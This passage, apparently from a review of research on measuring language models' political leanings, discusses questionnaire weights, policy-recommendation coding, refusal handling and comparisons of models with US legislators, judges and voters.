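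Some of the discarded answers were political. When the researchers asked GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, to rate its text about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, it replied that it did not like changing the subject but would do so this time. The study treats this reply as missing data. If models tend to avoid the people their governments dislike, removing those answers makes the models look more alike than they are.

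The researchers also tried different wordings of the prompts, testing each on 200 political figures, and kept the version that produced the fewest invalid answers. Asking for a moral evaluation often led to refusals, and starting a new conversation before the rating reduced them. These trials don't show that the map would look the same under another wording.

### Policy recommendations and a left-right label

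A model's sympathy for political figures may not reliably show which policies it favors, but researchers can ask models to propose policies and code the answers. Rozado (2025) did this for the United States in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He tested 20 conversational models, six base models and two models further trained on politically slanted text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

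One typical prompt asked the model to discuss how the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic such as immigration, energy or housing. Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, or 810 in total. A separate model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled each recommendation left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Rozado scored these labels −1, 0 and +1 and averaged the scores. All 20 conversational models wrote mostly left-leaning recommendations. So did the base models, though their lean was generally milder.

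This design avoids two problems with the study of political figures, because the texts are about policy and the same judge reads all of them. The two slanted models also roughly test the judge, which labelled their recommendations mostly as intended. But this shows only that the judge can tell strongly left-wing text from strongly right-wing text. The claim that ordinary models are left of centre depends on where the judge puts the midpoint, and Rozado did not have it label recommendations written by human politicians or policy analysts.

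The request may also push answers leftward. Someone asked to improve a policy is likely to propose government action, and a judge may read proposals for new programmes as left-leaning. Human experts answering the same prompt might show the same tilt. A leftward lean in general advice may also not carry over to concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models' left-of-centre lean on abstract questionnaires did not predict their votes in Swiss referendums.

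Rozado used three other measures, which also found a left-of-centre lean. Conversational models' word choices were closer to those of Democrats in Congress than to those of Republicans. Their comments on 290 public figures, again all rated by gpt-4o-mini, were more positive about those left of centre. They also scored left of centre on political questionnaires. He standardised the four results and averaged them into one ranking, which assumes a single political axis, as RILE does.

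Rozado's ranking agrees only partly with Buyl and colleagues' comparison of American models. Both studies place Gemini towards the progressive end and Grok towards the opposite end. But Buyl and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-4o similar to Grok, while Rozado ranks Grok second and GPT-4o seventeenth of the 20, starting from the least biased. The two studies used different political figures, prompts and judges, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

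### Scoring programmes that models write

Neither study treats a model the way the Manifesto Project treats a party. To do that, researchers would have models write complete policy programmes, split the programmes into statements, code the statements and calculate RILE along with separate economic and cultural scores. As of December 2026, no published study appears to do all of this, but the separate parts exist. For example, the Manifesto Project's own classifier has already coded the British manifestos of 2024, as Hanretty showed.

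The choice of prompt matters most. If researchers ask for "an election programme" without naming any topics, the emphasis comes from the model, as RILE requires, but the model may imitate a typical party instead of giving its own usual recommendations. If researchers supply the topics, they get comparable texts but determine the emphasis themselves. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, used 97 propositions, including 16 on the economy, taxes and labour and 13 on migration and citizenship. A different mix of topics would change a RILE score even if the model's positions on every topic stayed the same. Researchers could sensibly run both versions and use RILE only for the open one.

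Chatbots tend to write dense bullet points, which are hard to split into quasi-sentences. "Hire more teachers and more police" contains two, one in a left category and one in a right category, which cancel out. A classifier that assigns one code to the whole line would count it as either left or right. Researchers should therefore split the text into individual pledges, and do the same to the human manifestos they use for comparison.

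The Manifesto Project's classifier supplies the coding categories. Its results can be checked using prompts from *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026), which ask a model to label each sentence as left, right or neutral, and as Green-Alternative-Liberal, Traditional-Authoritarian-Nationalist or neutral. One version asks for both labels at once, but separate requests may be safer because one answer could influence the other. Coding sentence by sentence also helps avoid missing results. When Le Mens and Gallego submitted whole manifestos in one prompt, GPT-4 Turbo failed to return a social position for two of them. If a model codes its own programme, other coders should check the result, and humans should code a sample.

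The scoring rule could decide the result, as an invented programme of 100 statements shows:

| Subject of the statements | Number | In RILE | In a GAL-TAN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, education and market regulation | 22 | Left | Not counted |
| Business incentives and balanced budgets | 9 | Right | Not counted |
| Democracy and international cooperation | 8 | Left | Not counted |
| Law and order | 5 | Right | TAN |
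| Freedom and human rights | 4 | Right | GAL |
| Political authority | 3 | Right | Not counted |
| Environmental protection | 15 | Not counted | GAL |
| Support for multiculturalism | 4 | Not counted | GAL |
| Everything else | 30 | Not counted | Not counted |

The programme's RILE score is 21 − 30 = −9. Benoit and Laver's two scales split this into −13 on economics and +4 on social policy, so the programme looks economically left and slightly conservative. The GAL-TAN score in the last column, one of several possible versions, is 5 TAN statements minus 23 GAL statements, or −18, which is clearly liberal. Models that praise human rights and write about the climate could therefore be reported as culturally conservative in a study that used only the RILE categories.

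The programme is also too short to give a precise score. It has 12 socially right and 8 socially left statements, and Lowe and colleagues' approximation gives its logit score a 95% interval from −0.49 to 1.26, which includes zero, an even balance between right and left. Pooling ten drafts with the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 0.12 and 0.69. But a model's drafts repeat one another, so the formula would overstate the precision, and the variation between drafts is a better guide to the uncertainty.

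The scores would then need a human comparison, so the same coders should also process party manifestos cut to the same length. The 18 British manifestos in Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests would suit, because four to six political scientists coded each sentence.

To test whether one axis is enough, researchers would compare the economic and cultural scores across models, and again across drafts by the same model under different wordings. Rozado has published all his models' responses, so a first attempt at the coding would need no new text. His fixed list of topics rules out a meaningful RILE score, but coders could still score the economic and cultural recommendations separately and check whether the models furthest left on one are also furthest left on the other.

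## Questionnaires with separate economic and cultural scores

Researchers commonly place a language model politically by having it fill in a questionnaire written for people. Many of these questionnaires return two scores, one for economics and one for social or cultural questions. Their designers chose the two axes and assigned each statement to one of them before anyone had answered. Every model therefore gets two scores, even if a single number would describe the differences between models equally well. Checking this requires the correlation between the two scores across models, which most studies do not report.

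### The Political Compass Test and its weights

The best-known of these questionnaires is the Political Compass Test, online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. "Libertarian" here means opposed to strong authority and does not imply support for free markets, so a respondent can be on the "libertarian left".

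The website keeps its scoring rule secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They submitted 372 sets of random answers and fitted a linear model to 322 of the results. For the other 50, the model predicted both scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score. Another 43 affect the social score, and none affects both. The remaining statement, on whether a free market requires limits on monopolies, affects neither. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) counted 17 economic and 45 social statements in an earlier reconstruction.

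Both axes are 20 points long, so each economic statement has more weight. Changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social answer. This makes the economic score noisier. A respondent who answered at random would typically score about 2 points away from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 points away on the social axis.

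The weights for agreement also balance out on the economic axis but not on the social one. Agreeing counts as left on nine economic statements and as right on the other nine, while on the social axis it moves the score one way on 31 statements and the other way on only 12. A respondent who always picked the same extreme option would score about 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from zero on the social axis. If two models differed only in how readily they agree with statements, their economic scores would be nearly the same but their social scores would differ, which could look like a second political dimension.

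### Early placements and the effect of the prompt

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models in the winter of 2023–24, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which put them on the libertarian left. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre, but the Nolan Test, which has an economic and a personal axis, classified most of them as centrist.

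Paul Röttger and colleagues challenged this kind of result the same year. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that models' answers changed when the researchers forced them to pick one of the test's four options, and changed again with small rewordings or when the models could answer freely.

Kamal and colleagues then tested which factors matter, using four small open-weight chat models. Temperature and similar settings made almost no difference. The wording of the prompt often did, and so did fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model for four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, once on political text and once on text with no political content. They then checked whether each score had shifted significantly:

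| Model-and-task combinations with a significant shift | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Social score | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Economic score | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Neutral text shifted the scores about as often as political text. As Kamal and colleagues point out, people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so the test probably measures something besides politics. The text may have changed how readily the model agrees, but the study did not test this.

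Debevc and colleagues varied the prompt much more widely. They gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order. Switching between the 14 languages often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this prompt moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 set-ups tested, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The economic score moved by at most 0.81 points. The prompt raised agreement even with a statement of racial superiority, by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. Greater agreement would move mainly the social score because of the test's weights.

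### Twenty-six models on three questionnaires

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the Political Compass and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values. SapplyValues has 46 statements and separate axes for economics, authority and cultural progressivism. 8Values has 70 statements and separate axes for economics, diplomacy, civil liberty and social progress. Each model answered each questionnaire ten times.

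On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models were on the libertarian left. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was slightly on the authoritarian side. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest from the center, at −6.5 on the economic axis and −7.8 on the social axis. The 26 models averaged −3.69 and −4.32, almost the same as in Rozado's study two years earlier, although most of the models had changed.

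The researchers then gave seven other models the questionnaires in ten wordings and calculated how much of the variance in scores came from the choice of model and how much from the wording:

| Axis | Variance due to model | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| Political Compass, social | 94.8% | 0.6% |
| 8Values, economic | 98.1% | 0.4% |
| SapplyValues, economic | 94.5% | 0.9% |
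| SapplyValues, progressive | 90.1% | 1.7% |

This result is compatible with the earlier findings about wording because the studies measured different things. Kamal and colleagues asked whether wording shifted one model's score by more than chance. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the shift with the gaps between models. They found that rewording typically moved a score by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which could be more than chance but is small next to the range of the models' economic averages, from −6.3 to +3.0.

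The ten wordings were also very similar. They replaced "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with phrases such as "What is your view" or "Give your verdict", and left the statements, the options and the required answer format unchanged. Other choices matter more, such as how the model's answer is obtained. In the study, Llama 3 8B, a small tuned model from Meta, scored −3.7 on economics and −3.9 on the social axis when it wrote its answers, but −1.0 and −1.3 when the researchers took the option it gave the highest probability.

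Sakhawat and colleagues also had the 26 models judge the political slant of 1,063 news articles. A model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its mistakes, although 26 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### What the "authority" axis measures

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass's social axis reflects cultural values when language models take the test. Across the 26 models, the axis correlates at 0.64 with SapplyValues' measure of cultural progressivism, so models that score as more libertarian on the Political Compass tend to score as more progressive on SapplyValues. Its correlation with SapplyValues' authority axis is only 0.05, although the two should agree if the social axis measured attitudes to authority.

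In their other comparisons, however, the Political Compass's social axis correlates at 0.74 across the set of seven models with the civil liberty axis of 8Values, which is also supposed to measure attitudes to authority. This is as strong as its correlation with either measure of cultural progressivism (0.72 and 0.64). The authority axes of 8Values and SapplyValues barely correlate with each other. The evidence therefore shows that SapplyValues' authority axis differs from the others and that the other questionnaires do not separate authority from culture, but not that the Political Compass measures culture alone.

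Rozado's 2024 results support the cultural reading, though. One of the other tests, the Political Spectrum Quiz, scores authority and the "culture war" on separate axes. The chat models were clearly liberal on the culture-war axis, at −3.19, but did not differ significantly from neutral on authority. The content of the Political Compass also supports this reading, since many of its social statements are about religion, sex, abortion and bringing up children. It is therefore better to read "libertarian left" as "left and culturally liberal" than as a sign that a model distrusts the state. The social axis is also closer to GAL-TAN than its name suggests.

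### A score built from survey statements

Faulborn and colleagues object that the Political Compass's makers have published little about how they developed or tested it. Some of its statements are also loaded or, like one about astrology, irrelevant. They therefore added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, bringing the total to 89. Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 for the first label and 0.76 for the second.

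GPT-4 then rewrote each statement twice, once with the same meaning and once with the opposite political meaning. The original and both rewrites each appeared with ten introductions, ranging from none to "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times. Across 89 statements, this gave 30 × 3 × 11 × 89 = 88,110 responses.

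The score starts from the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The researchers calculate this separately for right-wing and left-wing statements, then combine the two:

bias = (B_right − B_left) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 20% of the right-wing economic statements and disagrees with 60%, so B_right is −0.4. It agrees with 70% of the left-wing ones and disagrees with 10%, so B_left is 0.6. Its economic bias is (−0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.5, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agreed with everything, B_right and B_left would both be 1 and its bias would be 0. So the formula corrects for a tendency to agree, unlike the Political Compass's social score, but not for caution. If half of the first model's clear answers became neutral, its score would shrink from −0.5 to −0.25. Cultural scores would shrink in the same way.

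The four base models scored near zero overall, though some had different economic and cultural scores. Their estimates were very uncertain because many of their answers were off topic or unclear. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and far to the right when asked to "please respond". The seven tuned models had more stable scores, mostly left of centre, with almost no difference between the economic and cultural axes. The most left-leaning scored about −0.5 on both. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, while GPT-4 was close to the centre.

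The choice of questionnaire changed some of these results. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass statements than on those from the World Values Survey. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 on economics and 0.6 on culture, which means they put about 85% and 80% of model pairs in the same order. Framing is one reason for the differences, since GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

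These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Later work confirms that tuned models lean left, but GPT-4's successors did not score near the centre as GPT-4 had. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored between −5 and −6 on both axes of the Political Compass. Part of this change may be due to the response format, since those models had to choose an option, while Faulborn and colleagues' models mostly answered in free text. Neither Sakhawat and colleagues' study nor Debevc and colleagues' covers the flagship models released since the spring of 2026.

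The later evidence on base models is weaker. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models before and after tuning:

| Model | Compass, economic | Compass, social | SapplyValues, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | −0.62 | −4.62 | 0.00 |
| 8B, tuned | −0.99 | −1.33 | 2.19 |
| 70B, base | −0.49 | −4.31 | −3.12 |
| 70B, tuned | −4.24 | −2.72 | 2.81 |

Tuning apparently made both models more progressive on SapplyValues and more authoritarian on the Political Compass. This combination is odd if the Compass's social axis tracks cultural progressivism, but the base models may simply have repeated one answer on the Compass. Both scored close to 0 on economics and about 4.5 points from zero on the social axis, nearly what Debevc and colleagues' weights give for a respondent who always picks the same extreme option. Their "libertarian" scores should not count as evidence of political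 leanings until someone has checked the individual answers.

### Stances by policy domain

Separate economic and cultural scores can still hide disagreements within each axis. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) instead scored models on eight policy domains, such as migration and the welfare state. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These websites compare a user's answers with those of parties. Six tuned models from 2023 or earlier answered English translations of the statements.

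A model's answer counted only if it passed several tests. The model had to give the same answer in a clear majority of 30 attempts, and keep it when the statement was reworded or the two answer options swapped places. It also had to give the opposite answer when the statement was negated or reversed. The last requirement was difficult for models. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as six student volunteers across rewordings, with a kappa of 0.89 against the students' 0.90. For negated statements, where perfect consistency would give a kappa of −1, the model scored only −0.36 and the students −0.69.

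The answers that passed agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Answers from the medium-sized and large models favoured a bigger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society. But answers from Llama 2 13B and the two larger models also supported law and order, and those from the medium-sized and large models moderately supported liberal economic policy, which is usually a right-wing position. The answers on migration generally took no clear side.

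Most of these contradictions are within a single axis. GAL-TAN, the cultural axis, puts law and order at one end and a liberal society at the other. Welfare and market liberalism conflict in the same way on the economic axis. A second axis would not reveal either conflict, because opposing answers on the same axis cancel out.

A model that agreed with everything would have failed the negation test, so agreeableness alone does not explain the pattern. However, the filter left fewer than six usable statements in some domains for some models, and the remaining statements may not represent their domain well.

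### Declining to answer

How a study treats refusals can matter as much as its choice of statements. In Rozado's 2024 study, 33% of GPT-4's responses were unusable, mostly because they contained a disclaimer about having no political preferences. Rozado repeated each such question up to ten times to get a usable answer. GPT-4's score therefore includes answers obtained by repeating questions, but doesn't show how often repetition was needed.

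In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) measured language models' tendency to decline to answer separately from their political position. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in American politics and let the language models answer in their own words. Another language model labelled each answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or as declining to answer. The researchers then fitted two item response theory models, which belong to the family of methods used for roll-call votes. The first estimates how inclined a language model is to decline, given that some statements provoke more refusals than others. The second uses the remaining answers to estimate how far left or right the language model is.

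ChatGPT 3.5 declined to take a side 92.55% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, 55.02% of the time. Wachter and colleagues also fine-tuned a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model, which declined between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time. When the original models did answer, their positions fell between those of the two fine-tuned versions. The researchers conclude that ordinary models avoid political questions more than they take sides, and that earlier studies overstated the models' bias by forcing them to choose.

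The first part of that conclusion is well supported for ChatGPT 3.5 in free text, but the second is less secure. A refusal rate of 92.55% leaves about eight answers per run through the 105 statements, which is little to base a position on. The study also has no human reference point, so a model that falls between two deliberately slanted models could still be well left of the average voter. Forced answers are also relevant to actual use, because a user who asks a chatbot to choose between two policies forces it to take a side. The study was a pilot with two old models, and newer ones may refuse much less.

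The study also cannot show whether economics and culture are separate, because it puts both kinds of statement on one left-right scale.

### How closely the two scores are correlated

Of the studies described here, only Sakhawat and colleagues report correlations between the economic and cultural axes, and their figures suggest that the two scores are nearly unrelated. The p-values imply 70 observations, so these correlations apparently come from the seven models in ten wordings each. The average scores they published for the 26 other models give a different result:

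| Correlation between economic left and cultural liberalism | Reported (apparently seven models) | 26 models | 26 models without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 8Values | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| SapplyValues | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

A single model has a large effect on the correlation between economic and social scores. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is close to the economic centre (−0.4) but more culturally liberal than most of the others (−5.8 on the social axis). The set of seven includes the related Grok 4.1 Fast, which is on the economic right (+3.0) and also culturally liberal (−5.6). Without Grok 4.1 Fast, the correlation on the Political Compass for the other six models is 0.87.

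With two standardised scores, the first principal component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is their correlation. On the Political Compass, this share is 50% for the seven models, 82% for the 26, and 92% for the 26 when Grok 4 is excluded. So most of these models differ mainly along one line, from moderately to strongly left and liberal, and the evidence for a second dimension comes largely from one company's models. That evidence is stronger on SapplyValues, where the first component explains only about 75% of the variance even without Grok 4. The 26 models are not independent, since eight of them come from OpenAI.

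Sakhawat and colleagues make a different argument for more dimensions. When they sort the models into two groups, the groups are more distinct on the four axes of 8Values than on the two axes of the Political Compass. But with any number of groups from three to nine, the Political Compass separates them better.

Economic and cultural scores can also be highly correlated without reflecting a single ideology. Debevc and colleagues calculated the percentage of each model's answers that were left-wing on economic questions and the percentage that were libertarian on social questions. Chance would give 50% on each. Gemma 3 1B, their smallest model, scored 50% on both, so its place near the centre shows only that its answers were unrelated to the statements' political direction. Gemma 3 27B scored 71% and 70%. Across the eight models, the two percentages correlate at 0.97, and within each family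 both rise with model size. The shared dimension may therefore be how consistently a model responds to what the statements say.

The Grok models' scores are hard to explain by inconsistent answers, which would put a model near zero on both axes. Grok 4.1 Fast is well away from zero on both, and it is on the economic right, while nearly all the other models are on the economic left.

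## Forty-three models among US legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters by giving the models bills, court cases and survey questions that these people had already voted on or answered. The Political Compass and similar questionnaires don't show how politicians or a representative sample of voters would answer. The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress but strongly liberal compared with ordinary voters. The researchers also report a second congressional axis, on which the models seem unusually liberal on civil rights. That axis is hard to interpret, and the survey data are better evidence of whether economic and cultural positions separate.

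### Three sets of human votes

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | 46 policy questions |
| People | 1,327 members of both chambers | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents in each of two surveys |
| Role given to the model | Member of the House | Supreme Court justice | US voter answering a survey |
| Scaling method | W-NOMINATE, two axes | IRT, one axis | First principal component |

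The surveys are the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to releases from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt for bills included a description of the measure and a statement that the Speaker had put it to a vote. Real legislators know which party supports a bill, but the models had this information only if the description revealed it.

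Only 1,444 of the 1,749 Supreme Court cases have recorded votes by individual justices. The other 305, mostly unsigned or summary decisions, cannot be used to tell whether a model resembles one justice more than another. The 43 models also far outnumber the justices, at most nine of whom vote on any case. If the researchers scaled models and justices together, as they did with models and legislators, disagreements among the models could shape the axis more than those among the justices.

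The survey has far more people than models, so the human answers determine its axis. The first component explains only 32% of the variance, which would imply a correlation of about 0.3 between any two of the 46 questions if all pairs were equally correlated. A voter's answer to one question therefore only roughly predicts their answer to another, and a single score leaves out much of what voters disagree about.

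### Why the same models look moderate and liberal

Most models fall between the parties when compared with legislators, and near the middle when compared with justices. Among survey respondents, they most resemble those who call themselves strong Democrats. How extreme a model looks depends partly on how spread out the comparison group is, and members of Congress are much more one-sided than voters.

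Aldahoul and colleagues measure one-sidedness with a variance. In the survey, they code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. If p is the share of conservative answers, then

variance = 4p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they divide evenly. For legislators and justices, the researchers measure how often each person votes with the majority of their own party or, for justices, their own side. For models voting on the same bills and cases, they measure how often the model sides with the Republican majority and how often with the Democratic one. The formula turns each variance back into an approximate split:

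| Group | Variance | Split it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Median legislator | 0.19 | 95% to 5% |
| Median justice | 0.30 | 92% to 8% |
| Models, survey (average) | 0.60 | 82% to 18% |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81% to 19% |
| Median model, bills | 0.66 | 79% to 21% |
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% to 27% |
| Median model, court cases | 0.99 | 55% to 45% |

A strongly partisan voter typically sides with one party about 80% of the time. In Congress, the median member sides with their own party 95% of the time, so someone who took the Democratic side on 80% of votes would stand out as a moderate. A model that is equally one-sided in both settings can therefore look partisan among voters but not in Congress.

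The models may also have voted less ideologically on bills and cases than on survey questions. A question about banning assault rifles has an obvious liberal answer, but the title of an appropriations bill or the facts of a procedural case often do not. Aldahoul and colleagues say this is why the models' votes scatter. They also say the models divide about evenly between the parties. That fits the court cases, but the variance on the bills implies a split closer to four to one. The typical model's votes on the court cases were close to coin tosses, so its place near the centre is weak evidence of moderate legal views.

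The rankings of individual models also change between settings. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on bills and cases but among the most liberal on the survey. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, is the most liberal on bills in the main analysis, but the supplement, which compares agreement rates for a single Congress, lists Llama 3.2 among the most Republican-leaning models. Neither result means much, because when the researchers changed the order of "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain", this model's votes on bills agreed with one another no more than expected by chance (kappa of about −0.10).

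The choice of midpoint matters too. The researchers rescale each survey issue so that the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1. In 2022 the median voter scored between 0.14 and 0.44 on all eight issues, closer to the strong Democrats. A model that scored 0.4 on climate would be nearer the Democratic end of the scale but to the right of the median voter.

### The second congressional axis

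When Aldahoul and colleagues add a second axis to the congressional map, the models no longer look moderate. The researchers interpret the axis as measuring views on civil rights and social justice and conclude that models are more liberal on it than most Democratic legislators. If so, a one-dimensional score would hide one of the models' most distinctive political traits.

But their description of the axis is inconsistent. They place the models "well above the Republican distribution" and also call the models' position liberal. W-NOMINATE does not fix which end of an axis is liberal. If the upper end is liberal, Democrats should generally be above Republicans too, so being above the Republicans would not by itself make a model more liberal than the Democrats. If the upper end is conservative, the models' position is conservative, the opposite of the stated conclusion.

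The researchers also report no fit statistics, so readers can't tell how many votes the second axis helps to explain. It probably helps to explain few votes among human legislators. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks found that the gain from a second axis in the Senate had shrunk to almost nothing by 2010, and most of the votes in the forty-three-model study are more recent.

The civil-rights label comes from the mid-twentieth century, when the issue split the Democrats. Voteview, which publishes NOMINATE estimates, lists other issues that have divided the parties internally at different times, including slavery, currency and nativism, on its *About the project* page. *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* (Caughey and Schickler, 2016) argues that NOMINATE's dimensions do not necessarily keep the same ideological meaning over time. Applying the label to Congresses since 2007 therefore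 requires new evidence.

CNN (2019) interpreted the second dimension of recent scores differently, as separating insiders from outsiders, or members who compromise from those who don't. Its examples of outsiders were Ocasio-Cortez and three other members of the Squad, who do not oppose civil rights. If this interpretation is right, a model's second score could reflect how readily it approves what congressional leaders put to a vote.

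A model that approved nearly every bill would produce this pattern. It would vote mostly with Democrats in the years they controlled the House and mostly with Republicans in the other years, so it would land near the middle of the left-right axis. It could also land far along an axis that separates members who usually support the leadership's bills from those who usually oppose them. This explanation is speculative, but counting each model's "Yay" votes would help test it.

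The second axis might also separate models from people. The models make up only about 3% of the voters in the table, but each votes on all 1,221 measures, while members of Congress vote only during their own terms. Since the first axis leaves little variation in human votes to explain, the differences from legislators that all the models share could be the largest remaining pattern. Researchers could rule this out by estimating both axes from legislators alone and then adding the models. They would also need to check that civil-rights bills divide legislators along the second axis.

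### Positions on separate issues

The survey gives a clearer view of the models' politics because the researchers score each issue separately. Across the two surveys, about half of the models' issue positions are left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% are right of the average strong Republican. The pattern is uneven in the published scores for 2022, which cover 39 models because Aldahoul and colleagues excluded four for refusals, unstable answers or sensitivity to answer order.

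| Issue, 2022 | Median voter | Median model | Models left of strong Democrats | Models right of strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 36 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35 | 0 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 | 3 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 | 5 |
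| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |

Nearly all the models are left of strong Democrats on spending and healthcare. On abortion and gun control, the models differ widely, and the median model is close to the median voter. A single left-right score hides this rough split between economic and cultural issues.

Averaging these scores within each group of issues shows how a model can look moderate without giving moderate answers:

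| Average score, 2022 | Spending and healthcare | Guns, immigration, abortion and police | All eight issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE (Microsoft) | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o is consistently liberal, so a single score would describe it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same overall average as the median voter, but that average would describe it badly because its economic score is left of strong Democrats and its cultural score is closer to strong Republicans.

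A comparison across all 39 models supports the same conclusion. Of these, 26 have identical scores on both spending and healthcare, yet their averages on the four cultural issues range from −0.22 to 0.67. The measured differences among these 26 therefore cannot come from those two economic issues. The models may still disagree about economics, because each issue score comes from only about four to eight questions. If most models choose the liberal answer to all of them, the scores cannot show which model is further left.

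Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the models' moderate overall position to this kind of offsetting. Their explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Phi 3.5 MoE, but few others. Only four of the 39 models have an eight-issue average within 0.05 of the median voter's, and the other 35 are all to the left of that range. The evidence of offsetting also comes from the survey, where most models look liberal, while they look moderate mainly on bills and court cases. The scatter in their votes is at least as good an explanation for their moderate position among members of Congress.

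The comparison with strong Democrats also makes the models look more extreme than they may be. Some strong Democrats gave a few conservative answers, which moves the group's average to the right. Anyone who gives the liberal answer to every question will therefore score to the left of that average, without holding a position that is unusual among Democrats. The share of strong Democrats who score to the right of each model would be more informative.

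The cultural pattern holds only partly in the 2024 survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.99 on a combined measure of guns and policing, close to its gun-control score of 1.05 on the 2022 survey. But its scores were much lower than on the 2022 survey for abortion (−0.21, compared with 0.70) and immigration (−0.04, compared with 0.50). The researchers gave the same model both surveys within a few weeks in 2026, so the difference must come from the questions. Its conservative answers to the 2022 survey therefore do not show a stable cultural position, except perhaps on guns.

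Economic issues also diverged more in 2024, when the survey included taxes. Grok 3, Grok 4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all scored −0.41 on welfare and housing but 0.71 on taxes, where the median voter scored 0.08. These models favour generous programmes more than strong Democrats do, but are closer to strong Republicans on taxes. Averaging the two issues into one economic score would hide this difference.

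Some of the most extreme scores may be artefacts. On a 2024 group of cultural questions, GLM 5 Turbo scored 4.41, more than four times the distance from the average strong Democrat to the average strong Republican. Scores are divided by the gap between these two groups, so a very small gap would make every other difference look large. Missing answers could also distort the scores of a model that often fails to choose an option.

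Aldahoul and colleagues used the issue scores to select models for their persuasion experiment, because a model that is liberal overall may be conservative on the policy under discussion.

### What the variance can show about consistency

The models' survey answers have an average variance of 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the median voter, and Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models are more consistent than most voters. The gap amounts to about four of the 46 answers. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about eight or nine answers on the respondent's less common side, and 0.79 to about twelve or thirteen.

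The variance also cannot reveal a second dimension, because it depends only on how many answers are conservative. Suppose two models each give nine conservative answers. One gives them to all six questions about guns and three about policing, while the other scatters them across eight issues. Both have a variance of 0.63, but the first model has a recognisable, separate position on guns and crime, while the other may be answering erratically.

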